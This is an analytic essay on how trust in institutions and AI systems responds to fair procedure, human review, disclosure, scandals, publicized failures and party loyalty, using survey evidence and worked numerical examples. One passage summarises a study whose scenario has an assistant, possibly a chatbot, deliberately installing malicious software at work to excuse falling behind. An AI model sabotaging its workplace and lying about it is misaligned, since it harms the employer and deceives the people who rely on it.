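MacCoun worries that the appeal of fair procedure leaves people open to manipulation, because it satisfies even those who lose. An authority could offer a sympathetic hearing instead of a just decision. That danger is real, but hearings still have value. Nagin and Telep hold that fair treatment has social value of its own, even though they doubt that it reduces crime. A hearing can also make decisions more accurate, because the person affected often knows something the authority doesn't, but only if what that person says can change the result.

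### Transparency and participation

Opening decisions to the public, a common remedy for distrust, should raise trust only where people find something better than they expected. Suppose people assume that councils get 8% of parking fines wrong. Two councils then publish their files, showing error rates of 2% and 14%. If residents respond sensibly, trust rises in the first town and falls by a similar amount in the second. A researcher who averaged the two would report that transparency has no effect on trust, even though it made trust more accurate in both towns.

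Norris finds that trust follows experts' ratings of government only in open societies, which gives a similar reason to doubt that accountability reforms will raise trust. A badly run country that opens up may lose trust that it held only because citizens lacked information. If reformers have promised ministers more trust, ministers may cancel the reform when it starts to work and trust falls.

Good procedure may do more to prevent losses of trust than to create gains. In the European experiment with residents' comments about a council's online services, a good process didn't raise trust, but a bad result clearly lowered it only when the process was bad too. Whether this effect is desirable depends on whether the bad result was correct. A good process helps a person accept a benefit refusal that followed the rules, but it also helps them accept a mistaken refusal, which then goes uncorrected.

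### Human review, explanation and disclosure in AI decisions

The public already wants procedural safeguards around AI. The OECD found that only about a third of people expect fair treatment from agencies that use AI. In Pew's survey on medicine, about half of Americans would accept AI translating for a patient only if a human reviewed its work, though they didn't know how carefully the reviewer would check.

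People learn less from a machine's courtesy than from a person's. When an officer listens patiently at the end of a shift, the effort is a clue to the officer's attitude. But a developer can make a chatbot thank every applicant and apologise for every delay by adding a line to its instructions, whether or not the system behind it is good.

*Human review* is informative only if reviewers catch errors. In each of two hypothetical housing offices, an AI system rejects 1,000 claims a year, 100 of them wrongly. Reviewers in the first office read each file and correct 80 of the errors, while those in the second have forty seconds per case and approve every rejection. Both offices write to applicants that "an officer has reviewed this decision". Applicants who know only this have no reason to trust one office more than the other, though the second leaves five times as many wrong rejections in place.

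Appeals can expose errors that nobody inside the office noticed, but the office can easily misjudge its error rate from them. Suppose it rejects 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly. Of those 100, 40 appeal, as do 60 of the 900 who were correctly rejected. The appeal panel overturns 36 of the wrong decisions and, by mistake, 3 of the right ones. A critic could report that 39% of appeals succeed, and the office could reply that it reversed only 3.9% of its rejections, but 10% of the rejections were wrong. To estimate that rate, the office has to check a random sample of the rejections that nobody appealed. It should also sample approvals, since people rarely appeal when they get money by mistake.

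A low number of appeals may mean that the system is accurate or that people have trouble finding the appeal form. If the office makes the form easier to find, successful appeals will probably rise, and the system will look worse even though the office is catching more of its errors.

An explanation helps when it gives a person something to check. "We rejected your claim because your monthly income is $4,200" lets an applicant who earns $2,400 spot the swapped digits, while "We considered all relevant factors" gives the applicant nothing to check. The stated reason must also be the real one. If the system rejected the claim because of the applicant's address, correcting the income figure will change nothing. An evaluator can test explanations by giving them to people who received correct decisions and people who received wrong ones, then counting how many in each group object. If 50% of the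 people with wrong decisions object and 10% of those with correct decisions do, the explanation helps people find errors. If 20% of each group objects, it doesn't, even if people are satisfied with it.

*Disclosure* means telling people that an AI system took part in a decision. Without it, a loan applicant may wrongly believe that a loan officer read the application, and trust the decision for that reason. Correcting that belief may well lower trust, but a bank shouldn't count this as a failure, because some of the earlier trust rested on the mistake. Disclosure alone doesn't give customers an error rate, so they can't judge from it how much to trust the system.

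### Telling a working procedure from a reassuring one

The number of times human reviewers overrule the system is easy to fake, though counting it is the natural way to check them. If the forty-second office told its reviewers to overturn 8% of rejections, they could pick 80 files at random. On average they would correct 8 wrong decisions and reverse 72 right ones, and their total would match the careful office's.

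A better check is to plant errors. The office mixes 50 rejections that it knows to be wrong and 50 that it knows to be right into the reviewers' ordinary work, and makes sure that no letters go out on these cases. The three kinds of reviewer then give very different results:

| Reviewer | Overturned among 50 wrong rejections | Overturned among 50 right rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the file | 40 | 0 |
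| Overturns 8% at random | 4 | 4 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 |

A reviewer who misses all 50 planted errors probably catches fewer than 6% of such errors, by the rule of three. The same method works for an appeal panel. The planted errors should resemble those the system makes, because reviewers who notice a missing signature may still overlook a wrong income figure.

This shows whether the procedure works. To find out whether people's trust depends on its working, the evaluator also needs a survey experiment that randomly assigns people one of three versions of a letter. The first says only that an officer reviewed the decision. The second adds that reviewers caught 40 of 50 planted errors, and the third adds that they caught none. Suppose 60% of people who read the first letter would depend on the office's decisions. If the share is 66% for the second letter and 30% for the third, people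 are responding to the quality of the review. If it is about 60% for all three, the word "reviewed" is enough to reassure people, and they would trust the office just as much if its reviewers were incompetent. Even a good result shows only how people respond when given the figures, so the office must publish them, preferably after an outside audit.

An office may mistake public reassurance for evidence that its decisions have improved. In that case, complaints will fall after it announces human review, but the share of wrong rejections in a random sample of closed cases will stay the same. The opposite mistake is to scrap a working appeals process because publicity about its successes lowered trust. The office's poll ratings will then recover, while the random sample will show more wrong rejections left uncorrected.

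## What scandals and failures do to trust

An appeals process that works well uncovers wrong decisions, and newspapers report some of them. Most people learn about failures this way, and they rarely hear about correct decisions. Only some failures should reduce trust. The evidence suggests that people respond to what a failure reveals, but also to how many failures they hear about and whether two systems look alike, both of which are poor guides to reliability.

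### Negative asymmetry

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. In his research on nuclear energy, bad events changed people's self-reported trust much more than good events did, a pattern known as *negative asymmetry*. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic (1993) described distrust as a side effect of participatory democracy rather than a result of public ignorance or irrationality. He argued that technological and social changes that systematically destroy trust amplify this effect.

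Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, asked 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and also found that bad news lowered trust more than good news raised it. But most of the British public already leaned against such food, and people tend to accept news that fits what they believe. Suppose opponents lose 4 points of trust after bad news and gain 1 after good news, while supporters lose 1 and gain 4. If 70% of the public are opponents, bad news lowers trust by 3.1 points on average and good news raises it by only 1.9. If 70% are supporters, the two figures are reversed, even though each group reacts to news exactly as before.

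Poortinga and Pidgeon's results mostly fitted this explanation. People with clear views for or against the technology interpreted events in line with those views. But among people in the middle, bad events still had more effect than good ones, so prior attitudes can't explain the whole pattern. In most surveys, Americans who dislike AI outnumber those who like it, so prior attitudes alone would probably give bad AI news somewhat more effect than good news in the United States.

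People can be right to lose more trust after a failure than they gain after a success, because a serious failure is often much stronger evidence about reliability. Suppose a well-run nuclear plant has a 1% chance of a serious accident in any year and a badly run plant has a 10% chance. A resident who thinks the local plant is equally likely to be either should be 52% confident that it is well run after a year without an accident (0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90)), but only 9% confident after a year with one (0.01 / (0.01 + 0.10)). Getting back to 50% would then take about 24 years without another accident.

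Trust can also be slow to fall. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports evidence from two surveys, about nuclear power and the food supply, that people's initial trust affected how they responded to news, as did the type of news. *How Adolescents and Adults Learn About Changes in the Trustworthiness of Others* describes an experiment in which players invested money with one partner who returned a lot and another who returned little, until both switched to returning a medium amount. Players then invested more with the partner who had improved, but no less with the one who had got worse. Users might similarly keep trusting an AI system with a good record after an update makes it moderately worse.

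### Corruption scandals

Real scandals are better evidence than hypothetical events, which show what people expect to feel. A scandal that breaks during a survey is especially useful. On 31 January 2013, the Spanish newspaper *El País* published records in the handwriting of Luis Bárcenas, treasurer of the governing Partido Popular. They indicated that the party had taken illegal donations and paid cash bonuses to senior members. Interviewers for the European Social Survey had started in Spain eight days earlier, so it was more or less chance whether they reached someone before or after the story.

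On a scale from 0 to 10, the 230 people who answered before the story rated their trust in politicians at 2.3 on average, and the 1,198 who answered between then and the end of February rated it at 1.8. Adjusted for differences between the two groups, the drop was 0.45 points, nearly half of the trust that governments in southern Europe lost in the Great Recession by Lee's estimate. Researchers repeated the analysis with 1,000 made-up scandal dates, and only 4.8% of them produced a similar drop. The real effect may have been larger, because another newspaper had written about Bárcenas on 18 January and some people in the first group had probably read it.

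The loss faded within months. It was 0.50 points among people who answered in the first week, but averaged 0.32 points among everyone who answered up to 12 May and was no longer statistically significant. The second figure includes the February answers, so the loss in April and May must have been even smaller.

Local scandals seem to damage trust for longer. *Trust no more?* (Solé Ollé and Sorribas, 2018) combines records of Spanish local scandals from 1999 to 2009 with a 2009 survey of trust in local politicians. Perceptions of corruption gradually returned to their old level after a scandal, but trust took longer to recover. Solé Ollé and Sorribas attribute this to side effects of the scandals, including fragmented local governments and strained budgets. If they are right, many residents were reacting to a local government that now worked badly rather than to the original corruption, and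 that is a sound reason for low trust. The survey took place only once, though, so the estimate of how long trust takes to recover depends on comparing towns with old scandals to towns with recent ones.

Findings differ on whether party loyalty reduces the loss of trust after a scandal. People who had voted for Bárcenas's party lost about as much trust in politicians as everyone else. In earlier work on local scandals, Solé-Ollé and Sorribas-Navarro (2014) found a larger loss among people with no ideological attachment to the accused party.

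Voters also seem able to tell a serious case from a weak one. *Corruption scandals, voter information, and accountability* (Costas-Pérez, Solé-Ollé and Sorribas-Navarro, 2012) found that incumbents lost up to 14% of their vote when they faced corruption charges and the press covered the case heavily. They lost nothing when a court dismissed the case or a complaint went no further. The study measured votes rather than trust, but it is some evidence that the public can judge failures sensibly. However, these voters had help from the courts and the press, and few AI failures go through anything like a trial.

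### Investigations that cost the investigator support

An institution that exposes its own failures might expect to gain public support. Xi Jinping, China's leader, said in 2014 that fighting corruption would win the people's support. His campaign had investigated 350,000 officials by October 2017. In *How corruption investigations undermine regime support*, Wang and Dickson tested how the investigations affected support, using surveys of 3,874 people in 2010 and 4,128 in 2014 in the same 49 cities and urban districts. They compared how support changed in provinces with many investigations and in provinces with few.

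For every 200 additional corruption investigations in a province, which is about the provincial average, support for the central Communist Party fell by 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Support fell only among people who had thought officials were honest. People who already thought badly of officials learned nothing new. Wang and Dickson note that they measured the effect of more investigations compared with fewer. Every province had some, so the surveys can't show whether the campaign as a whole raised or lowered support.

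Respondents in all these provinces were judging the same central Party, and the heavily investigated provinces had not been measurably more corrupt before the campaign. The difference between provinces therefore came from how much people had heard, not how honest the Party was. The disillusioned respondents could still be right, since the people who had heard less may have been too trusting.

The damage may also be temporary. In *Exploring the dynamics of corruption perceptions in sustained anti-corruption campaigns*, Pan, Shu and Ye report growing evidence that investigations look bad in the short run but later lead people to think corruption has declined. An AI company that starts publishing its incidents should likewise expect to lose trust at first, mainly among customers who had assumed incidents were rare.

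### One-sided feedback

A person who stops trusting after a failure also stops collecting evidence. *Why So Cynical?*, a 2010 paper by psychologists Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning, tested whether this keeps people too suspicious of each other. Participants could keep €7.50 or send it to a stranger. If they sent it, it grew to €30, and the stranger either split it evenly or kept it all. A participant who sent the money would therefore gain or lose €7.50, so by the reliance formula, sending it paid on average if more than half of strangers would share.

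PsyBlog's *The Trust Gap* reports that 120 participants watched short videos of 56 strangers and estimated that 52% of them would share, when 80% did. According to *Trust as a personal resource*, by Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues, some participants then learned nothing about what the strangers had done, some learned only about those they had trusted, and some learned about all of them. Only the last group corrected its pessimism, raising its estimate to 71%. Participants who learned only about the strangers they had trusted stayed too cynical, because they never found out about the honest people they had turned down.

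Someone who gave up on chatbots in 2023, after one invented a court case, has not seen how later models would have answered and so has no way to notice an improvement. A tax office could supply the missing feedback by showing people who phoned an adviser how its chatbot would have answered the same question.

In the game, a player who trusts a stranger always finds out what the stranger did, but a taxpayer who follows a chatbot's bad advice may not find out for years that it was wrong. Non-users can stay too wary of AI because they get no feedback from using it, but regular users aren't necessarily well informed either.

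### More failures from a better system

News of failures can increase while a system becomes more reliable, simply because more people use it. Suppose an AI system improves like this:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks a month | 1 million | 20 million |
| Error rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Failures a month | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The new version has a tenth of the old one's error rate but performs twenty times as many tasks, so it produces twice as many failures. The number of failures rises whenever use grows by a larger factor than the error rate falls.

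If each user gives the system ten tasks a month, a typical user saw a failure about once in eight years with the old version and would see one about once in 83 years with the new version. Almost every user's own experience has improved, but newspaper readers see more reports of failure. If one failure in 200 becomes a story, the number of stories rises from 5 a month to 10. If editors also grow more interested in AI and cover one failure in 50, it rises to 40.

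Lists of incidents also don't show how often AI systems fail. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) cites a count of more than 370 incidents that the press linked to AI and algorithms over three years, 140 of them in government. Nobody can turn that count into an error rate without knowing how many decisions the systems made and how many failures the press did not report.

The total number of failures still matters for some purposes. A regulator who has to compensate victims needs twice the budget for 2,000 failures as for 1,000. Whether society is worse off depends on what would have happened to the other 19 million tasks without the system. If people would have done them with an error rate of 1 in 500, they would have made 38,000 errors, compared with the system's 1,900. If nobody would have attempted them, the 1,900 errors are new, and somebody has to weigh them against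 the benefit of the tasks that went well. But someone deciding whether to rely on the system for one task needs the error rate, and should trust the new version more.

### Algorithm aversion

People may lose more trust in a machine than in a person after the same error. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey made this idea famous in 2015 as *algorithm aversion*. According to Longoni and colleagues' summary of the research, people had no preference between a human adviser and an algorithm when they did not know how well either performed. After seeing the adviser make a mistake, they reduced their reliance more if the adviser was an algorithm.

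Abandoning a model after seeing it make a mistake can lead to worse forecasts. If a model gets 20 forecasts in 100 wrong and a human expert gets 30 wrong, someone who abandons the model for the expert after its second mistake will end up with more mistakes. It makes more sense to compare the two error rates, and one or two visible errors are little evidence of either.

Later studies narrowed the claim. The review by Longoni and colleagues cites work from 2021 in which the extra penalty did not appear if the algorithm could learn. Other work found that people favour algorithms for quantitative estimates, or when they are worried about unfair treatment. People are also less outraged when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does, and more forgiving of a brand when an algorithm caused the harm. All these experiments predate ChatGPT, and most of their algorithms did one narrow job, so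 the size of the effect may be quite different for today's general-purpose models.

A newer explanation fits such models better. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes research in which people assumed that whatever is hard for humans is also hard for AI. This is a reasonable rule for judging people, since someone who can't add up a restaurant bill is unlikely to be good at calculus. But a model can fail at something that easy and still do calculus very well, so one silly mistake is weak evidence about its harder work. The same rule causes over-trust when people see a model solve a difficult problem and assume it will manage the easy ones.

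### When one system's failure counts against others

Longoni and colleagues tested whether the failure of one AI system lowers people's expectations of another. In one of their 13 experiments, participants read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care had mistakenly dropped from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the error and half that a person had. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations for the state of Kentucky.

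| Experiment | After an algorithm's error | After a person's error |
|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Social security, nationally representative sample | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| Benefit fraud, technology workers | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| Unemployment benefits, with a stated average error rate | 5.44 | 4.77 |

Nobody rated the second system before reading about the first, so part of the gap in the first three rows could reflect a general belief that algorithms make more mistakes. The fourth experiment makes this less likely, because the gap remained even though all participants were told that 35% to 40% of benefit calculations are wrong on average. Participants who scored higher on a test of AI knowledge generalised just as much as the others.

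The cause seems to be a belief that algorithms are all alike. Participants rated algorithms as much more similar than they rated people who do the same job, and this belief statistically accounted for most of the gap. When the researchers told participants that the systems differed widely, the gap disappeared.

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) found a similar spillover in moral judgments, which are related to trust but not the same. In the study's story, an assistant deliberately installed malicious software at work as an excuse for falling behind. Participants then thought worse of the assistant's whole group, whether chatbot or human assistants. In a second experiment with 684 people, the assistant had a name and the groups were "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general". The AI assistant's behavior still made participants think worse of AIs in general, but the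 human assistant's behavior no longer had this effect on their view of humans in general. Part of this difference is reasonable, because people have met thousands of other people and know that most don't sabotage their workplaces, while few participants can have had such broad experience of AI.

The effect has persisted since chatbots arrived. In *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) report four experiments in different settings in which people again generalised more from AI errors than from human errors. The researchers attribute this to a perception that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes.

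Whether the generalisation is a mistake depends on what the systems have in common. Longoni and colleagues point out that American government agencies either build their own systems or buy them from different contractors, so a fault in Arkansas's system may not exist in Kentucky's. But if both states bought the same software, Kentucky's residents would be right to worry. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) makes this point about hiring, where many employers may use the same algorithm and a candidate's outcome depends on all of those employers' decisions.

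Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. The blog post *We're All Wrong in the Same Places* describes a comparison of more than 350 models. When models failed on the same question, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and the best models agreed most. So someone outside the field who hears that one leading chatbot got a medical question wrong has some reason to doubt the others on that question, but the mistake would be a poor reason to doubt a driverless car.

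### AI news and American opinion in 2026

American opinion of AI improved in the autumn of 2026 despite plenty of alarming news about it, including calls from AI leaders to slow its development. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports that 42% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 51% unfavourably in September. By the first days of October, 46% viewed it favourably and 45% unfavourably.

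Net favourability rose by ten points in a month. If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, the margin of error on that change would be around eight points, so the rise is probably real but could be much smaller than ten points. Among Republicans, net favourability rose by 16 points, shortly after President Trump hosted a summit with technology companies. Republicans had been slightly more favourable than that in December 2025, so September may have been a brief dip.

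Incidents may still affect opinion. Good and bad news arrived together, with a third of Americans reporting an equal mix of the two, and favourability is not the same as trust. No published survey seems to have isolated the effect of an AI incident in 2026. The Spanish scandal suggests a way to do this. A pollster could interview a random sample of people every day. When a serious failure became public, the people interviewed in the week before would serve as the comparison group. The interviews would need to continue for at least three months, since the loss of trust in Spain faded in about that time.

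### Which failures should lower trust

Some loss of trust after a failure is healthy. Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, argue that people need to be able to recognise reasons not to rely on a system, and a failure can be one. How strong a reason it is depends on how often such failures happen, how severe they are, what causes them and whether anyone concealed them.

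A failure that fits the published error rate gives no new information about a system's reliability. A system with a published rate of 1 error in 10,000 tasks that does 20 million tasks a month should produce about 2,000 failures a month, and chance would rarely move that total by more than 90 either way. A month with 2,050 failures is therefore ordinary, but 3,000 means that the system has got worse, the tasks have got harder, or the published rate was wrong.

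One failure can show that errors are more harmful than anyone had assumed. Suppose a correct answer gains a user $10 and an error seems to cost $990. Relying on a system is then worthwhile only if it is right more than 99% of the time, and a system that is right 99.9% of the time easily qualifies. If an incident reveals that an error typically costs $99,990, the threshold rises to 99.99%. People should then stop relying on the system for that task, even though its reliability hasn't changed.

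A company that hides a failure gives people reason to doubt its honesty and every other figure it has published. Suppose a company has disclosed ten failures, and a journalist independently finds five, of which only two were disclosed. If the company disclosed about the same share of all its failures, the true total is closer to 25 than ten. Concealment also made matters much worse for the driverless-car company Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023.

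*Cause.* A failure should lower trust in whichever systems share its cause, and an evaluator can test whether the public draws the line in the right place. Suppose chatbot A gives dangerous medical advice because of a fault in its underlying model. Chatbot B has a different name and appearance but uses the same model, while chatbot C looks just like A and uses a different one. Surveys in two towns before and after the incident might show these changes in trust:

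| | Eastville | Westville |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | −15 | −15 |
| Chatbot B, same model | −2 | −12 |
| Chatbot C, same appearance | −12 | −2 |

Residents of both towns lost trust in chatbot A after it failed, so a survey that asked only about A would find no difference between them. Westville's residents also lost trust in B, which shares the fault that caused the failure, perhaps because their local paper named the model. Eastville's residents instead lost trust in C, which only looks like A, so they now trust C too little and remain exposed to the fault in B. The evaluator can also be wrong about the cause. If so, testing all three chatbots on the question A got wrong will show C making the same error or B answering correctly.

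## Separating party loyalty from judgments of reliability

If an election had taken place between the two Eastville surveys, some of the change in trust might have come from its result and not from the chatbot's bad advice. Party loyalty is easiest to see when supporters of the more trusting party become the less trusting group, while the institution stays much the same. This has happened with Americans' trust in elections and, more recently, in AI.

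### Confidence in elections

The table shows the share of voters who told Pew Research Center that officials had run the election at least somewhat well across the country. The 2020 and 2024 figures come from Pew's *Voters’ evaluations of the 2024 election process* (2024), and the 2026 figures come from *Pew survey finds 83% of voters say midterms were run well nationwide* (2026).

| Election | Winner | Democratic candidates' voters | Republican candidates' voters | All voters |
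|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Democrats | 94% | 21% | 59% |
| 2024 | Republicans | 84% | 93% | 88% |
| 2026 (midterms) | Democrats | 97% | 63% | 83% |

In October 2024, 57% of Donald Trump's supporters expected officials to run the election well. After he won, 93% of his voters said officials had done so. Among Kamala Harris's supporters, the share fell from 90% to 84%. Some procedures changed between 2020 and 2024, and fewer people voted by mail, but those changes can't explain shifts that happened within a few weeks.

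Gaps like these aren't inevitable. Pew Research Center's *Confidence in vote count and election administration* (2018) found that, just after Democrats won the House of Representatives, 87% of Republicans and 86% of Democrats were confident in their local vote count.

A voter can also lose trust after a defeat without reasoning badly. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 20% chance that the other side will rig the election, that a rigged election is a certain defeat, and that a fair one is a coin toss. After a defeat, the chance that someone rigged it is

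0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 33%.

This voter's confidence in the count falls from 80% to 67% after a defeat and rises to 100% after a victory, although the result contains no direct information about how carefully anyone counted. The reasoning is only as sound as the initial suspicion, and a defeat that was likely anyway is weak evidence of a bad count. If the voter's side had a 90% chance of losing a fair election, a defeat should raise the suspicion only from 20% to 22%. A recount or an audit would be far better evidence than the result.

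Republicans' confidence has swung more than this kind of reasoning easily justifies. NPR's *Trump initially accepted the midterm results* (2026) reports that 22% of Republicans trusted the national count in 2020, more than 80% in 2024 and 52% in 2026. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California San Diego, told NPR that swings of about ten points would be closer to the ideal.

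Defeat doesn't fully explain the latest fall in confidence, though. UC San Diego's *Trust in Elections Declines across Party Lines Ahead of 2026 Midterms* (2026) reports that by January 2026, ten months before the midterms, confidence had already dropped 17 points among Republicans and 13 among Democrats. The States United Democracy Center's *Survey*, which interviewed the same 1,222 people just before and just after the midterms, found that the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in elections rose only from 34% to 39%.

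Democrats in that survey moved much more, from 56% confident to 73%. Winning probably helped, but many had also feared federal interference at polling places. A week before the vote, AP's *Democrats' faith in election results is falling but exceeds Republicans'* (2026) reported that the overwhelming majority of Democratic voters called the president's attempts to influence elections a major problem. The feared interference at polling places didn't happen, so some of their new confidence was sensible.

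### When the presidency changes hands

A new president replaces the people at the top of the government, so people have more reason to change how much they trust the government after an election than how much they trust a vote count. In 2019 Morisi, Jost and Singh measured this change in trust in government, using data from 48 surveys between the early 1970s and 2016, according to Pacific Standard's *Many Conservatives Only Trust Government When Their Party Is in Power*. Morisi's *Republicans trust the government more than Democrats do under their own presidents* reports that conservatives trusted the government up to 16 points more when the president was from their party, and that liberals' trust rose less when the president was from theirs.

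That difference between the two sides may be closing. In *Origin of (A)symmetry*, Teeselink and Melios (2025) found that the effect has grown steadily since 1974, and faster among Democrats than Republicans. The effect is stronger among highly educated people, who have moved to the left in recent years. Teeselink and Melios worry that people who are sceptical only of the other side's governments can't hold their own party to account.

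Pew Research Center (2026) has asked before several elections whether people are confident that the vote will be fair and accurate. The answers partly follow the presidency:

| Survey | President | Republicans | Democrats | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Trump | 75% | 46% | 59% |
| August 2022 | Biden | 46% | 81% | 64% |
| July 2024 | Biden | 47% | 77% | 61% |
| July 2026 | Trump | 55% | 58% | 55% |

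The two parties swapped places when Biden replaced Trump, then hardly moved while Biden stayed in office. In the last row, with a Republican president again, Republicans were 20 points less confident than in April 2020 and Democrats were 12 points more confident, so the president's party can't be all that mattered. Six years of argument about elections seem to have had a lasting effect that the change of president didn't undo.

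The partisan gap in trust in federal agencies also reversed. *State of the facts 2026* (2026), from the polling centre AP-NORC, reports that the share of Republicans with a great deal or quite a bit of trust in the agencies rose from 26% in 2024 to 49% in 2026. Among Democrats, it fell from 72% to 41%.

This reversal is harder to interpret than the one in October and November 2024, because the agencies themselves changed. In 2025 the new health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines. Someone who had trusted the CDC because of those advisers had a good reason to reconsider, whatever their party. AP-NORC asked about federal agencies in general, so its results can't show how much of the change concerned health.

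A pollster could separate the two explanations by asking about two of the CDC's jobs, one that new leaders had changed and one they had left alone. If Democrats' trust in the CDC's vaccine advice fell 30 points and their trust in its flu case counts fell 5, most of those who lost trust would be responding to the change. If both fell 30 points, they would be reacting to the administration as a whole.

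### The reversal on AI

Democrats and Republicans have switched places in the same way on whether AI will act in the public interest. In late 2024, Rutgers found that 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that it would. By August 2026, Rutgers found that 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans were. Overall confidence stayed at about 46%.

The overall figure of 46% does not show the opposite shifts among Democrats and Republicans. Suppose Democrats, Republicans and everyone else each make up a third of adults. The Democrats' 12-point fall then lowers the overall figure by 4 points and the Republicans' 11-point gain raises it by 3.7, so the two almost cancel. At least eight adults in every hundred must have changed their answer, unless people changed party instead.

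Party switching is unlikely to explain the drop. For departures alone to lower the Democratic figure from 56% to 44%, at least 21 of every 100 Democrats would have had to leave the party, all of them confident in AI. It would be very unusual for a party to lose that many people and then win both houses of Congress, as the Democrats did in November.

Democrats and Republicans had access to the same AI models, which improved a great deal in those two years. If people had been judging reliability, and had noticed the same things, their views should have moved in the same direction.

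Other surveys appear to show a much weaker party effect. Roser reports that in Pew's June 2026 survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI, and only about one in ten in each party were more excited than concerned. Party is therefore a poor predictor of whether people worry about AI. By comparison, the parties were 34 points apart after the 2026 midterms on whether officials had run the elections well.

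But a gap can be small because party hardly matters or because the two groups have recently passed each other. Figures in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) imply that 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited in 2023. Over three years, Republican concern fell by ten points and Democratic concern rose by ten, while the overall share stayed at 52%. This repeats the Rutgers pattern in a probability sample with a different question.

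The size of the gap also depends on what pollsters ask. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans call the risks of AI very serious. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* found that AI's net favourability was 17 points among Republicans and 2 among Democrats, but described this divide as smaller than on most other issues.

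The parties nearly agree on policy. In the Rutgers survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI. But they may disagree about who should regulate it. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports that in February 2026, 74% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. If the two surveys reached similar people, at least 36% of Democrats (62 + 74 − 100) want strict regulation but have little or no confidence in the government to do it effectively.

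### Does it matter who controls the technology?

Partisans could reply that they are being rational. AI will serve the public interest only if the people in charge of it want it to, and those people changed in January 2025. A Democrat and a Republican who want different things from AI policy can therefore change their trust in AI in opposite directions and both be right.

To compare how much different kinds of trust shifted along party lines, let r be the change in trust among Republicans and d the change among Democrats. The *common shift* is (r + d)/2, and the *party shift* is (r − d)/2. Pew reports the share of people who lack confidence, so the table reverses the sign of Pew's figures.

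| Trust or confidence in | Republicans | Democrats | Common shift | Party shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies, 2024 to 2026 (AP-NORC) | +23 | −31 | −4 | 27 |
| US government to regulate AI, 2024 to 2026 (Pew) | +9 | −20 | −5.5 | 14.5 |
| AI to act in the public interest, 2024 to 2026 (Rutgers) | +11 | −12 | −0.5 | 11.5 |
| US companies to use AI responsibly, 2024 to 2026 (Pew) | +7 | −6 | +0.5 | 6.5 |

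The party shift is largest for agencies that the president runs and smallest for private companies, as the rational reply predicts. The reply also fits opinions of foreign regulators. Anderson and Bishop report that in March 2025, 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively and 36% trusted the United States. Among Republicans, a third trusted the European Union and 54% trusted the United States.

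Party loyalty alone would also predict much the same pattern, because people associate agencies with a party more strongly than they do companies. Opinions of the companies have become more partisan too. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and is now 12 points higher. Sam Altman led the company throughout, so a change of leader can't explain the shift, but a change in how close technology companies were to the White House might. Someone who worries about political influence over AI could reasonably care about that.

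The reply is strongest for questions about intentions and weakest for questions about accuracy. An election result doesn't change how many tumours an X-ray model misses. If a hospital kept the same model and staff, and the error rate stayed the same, a shift in trust along party lines after an election would be unwarranted. The reply could still justify such a shift for a chatbot that answers questions about vaccines, if officials had pressured the company to change the answers, but somebody can check whether they changed by asking the chatbot the same questions before and after.

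The common shift also needs careful interpretation, because it doesn't measure performance. Suppose the presidency passes from a Democrat to a Republican, and trust rises 16 points among Republicans but falls 8 among Democrats. The common shift is then +4, even if the government works as it did before. Comparing two dates when the same party held the presidency avoids most of this problem.

### Loyal answers and sincere ones

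Some of the party gap may come from *expressive answering*, in which respondents use a question to show support for their side rather than to report what they believe. A Republican who privately thinks the count was accurate might tell a pollster it wasn't, as a way of saying that the wrong party won.

Researchers can detect answers given out of party loyalty rather than belief when the right answer is obvious. Just after Trump's 2017 inauguration, Schaffner and Luks (*Misinformation or Expressive Responding?*, 2018) showed people unlabelled photographs of the crowds there and at Barack Obama's inauguration in 2009, and asked which showed more people. Obama's crowd was obviously larger, but 15% of Trump's voters picked the photograph of Trump's crowd, compared with 2% of Hillary Clinton's voters. Probably few of that 15% thought Trump's crowd looked bigger.

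Most questions can't be answered by looking at a photograph, so another method is to pay people for accuracy. *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) found that small payments for correct answers, and for admitting ignorance, sharply reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans on factual questions. For an AI system, a pollster could ask how many of 100 tax questions a chatbot will answer correctly, and offer a random half of the sample $5 for coming close to the number it got right in testing. If Republicans guess 78 and Democrats 58 without payment, but 74 and 66 with it, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 8. This would suggest that about 60% of the original gap came from party loyalty, or at least from careless answers, rather than from different beliefs about the chatbot's reliability.

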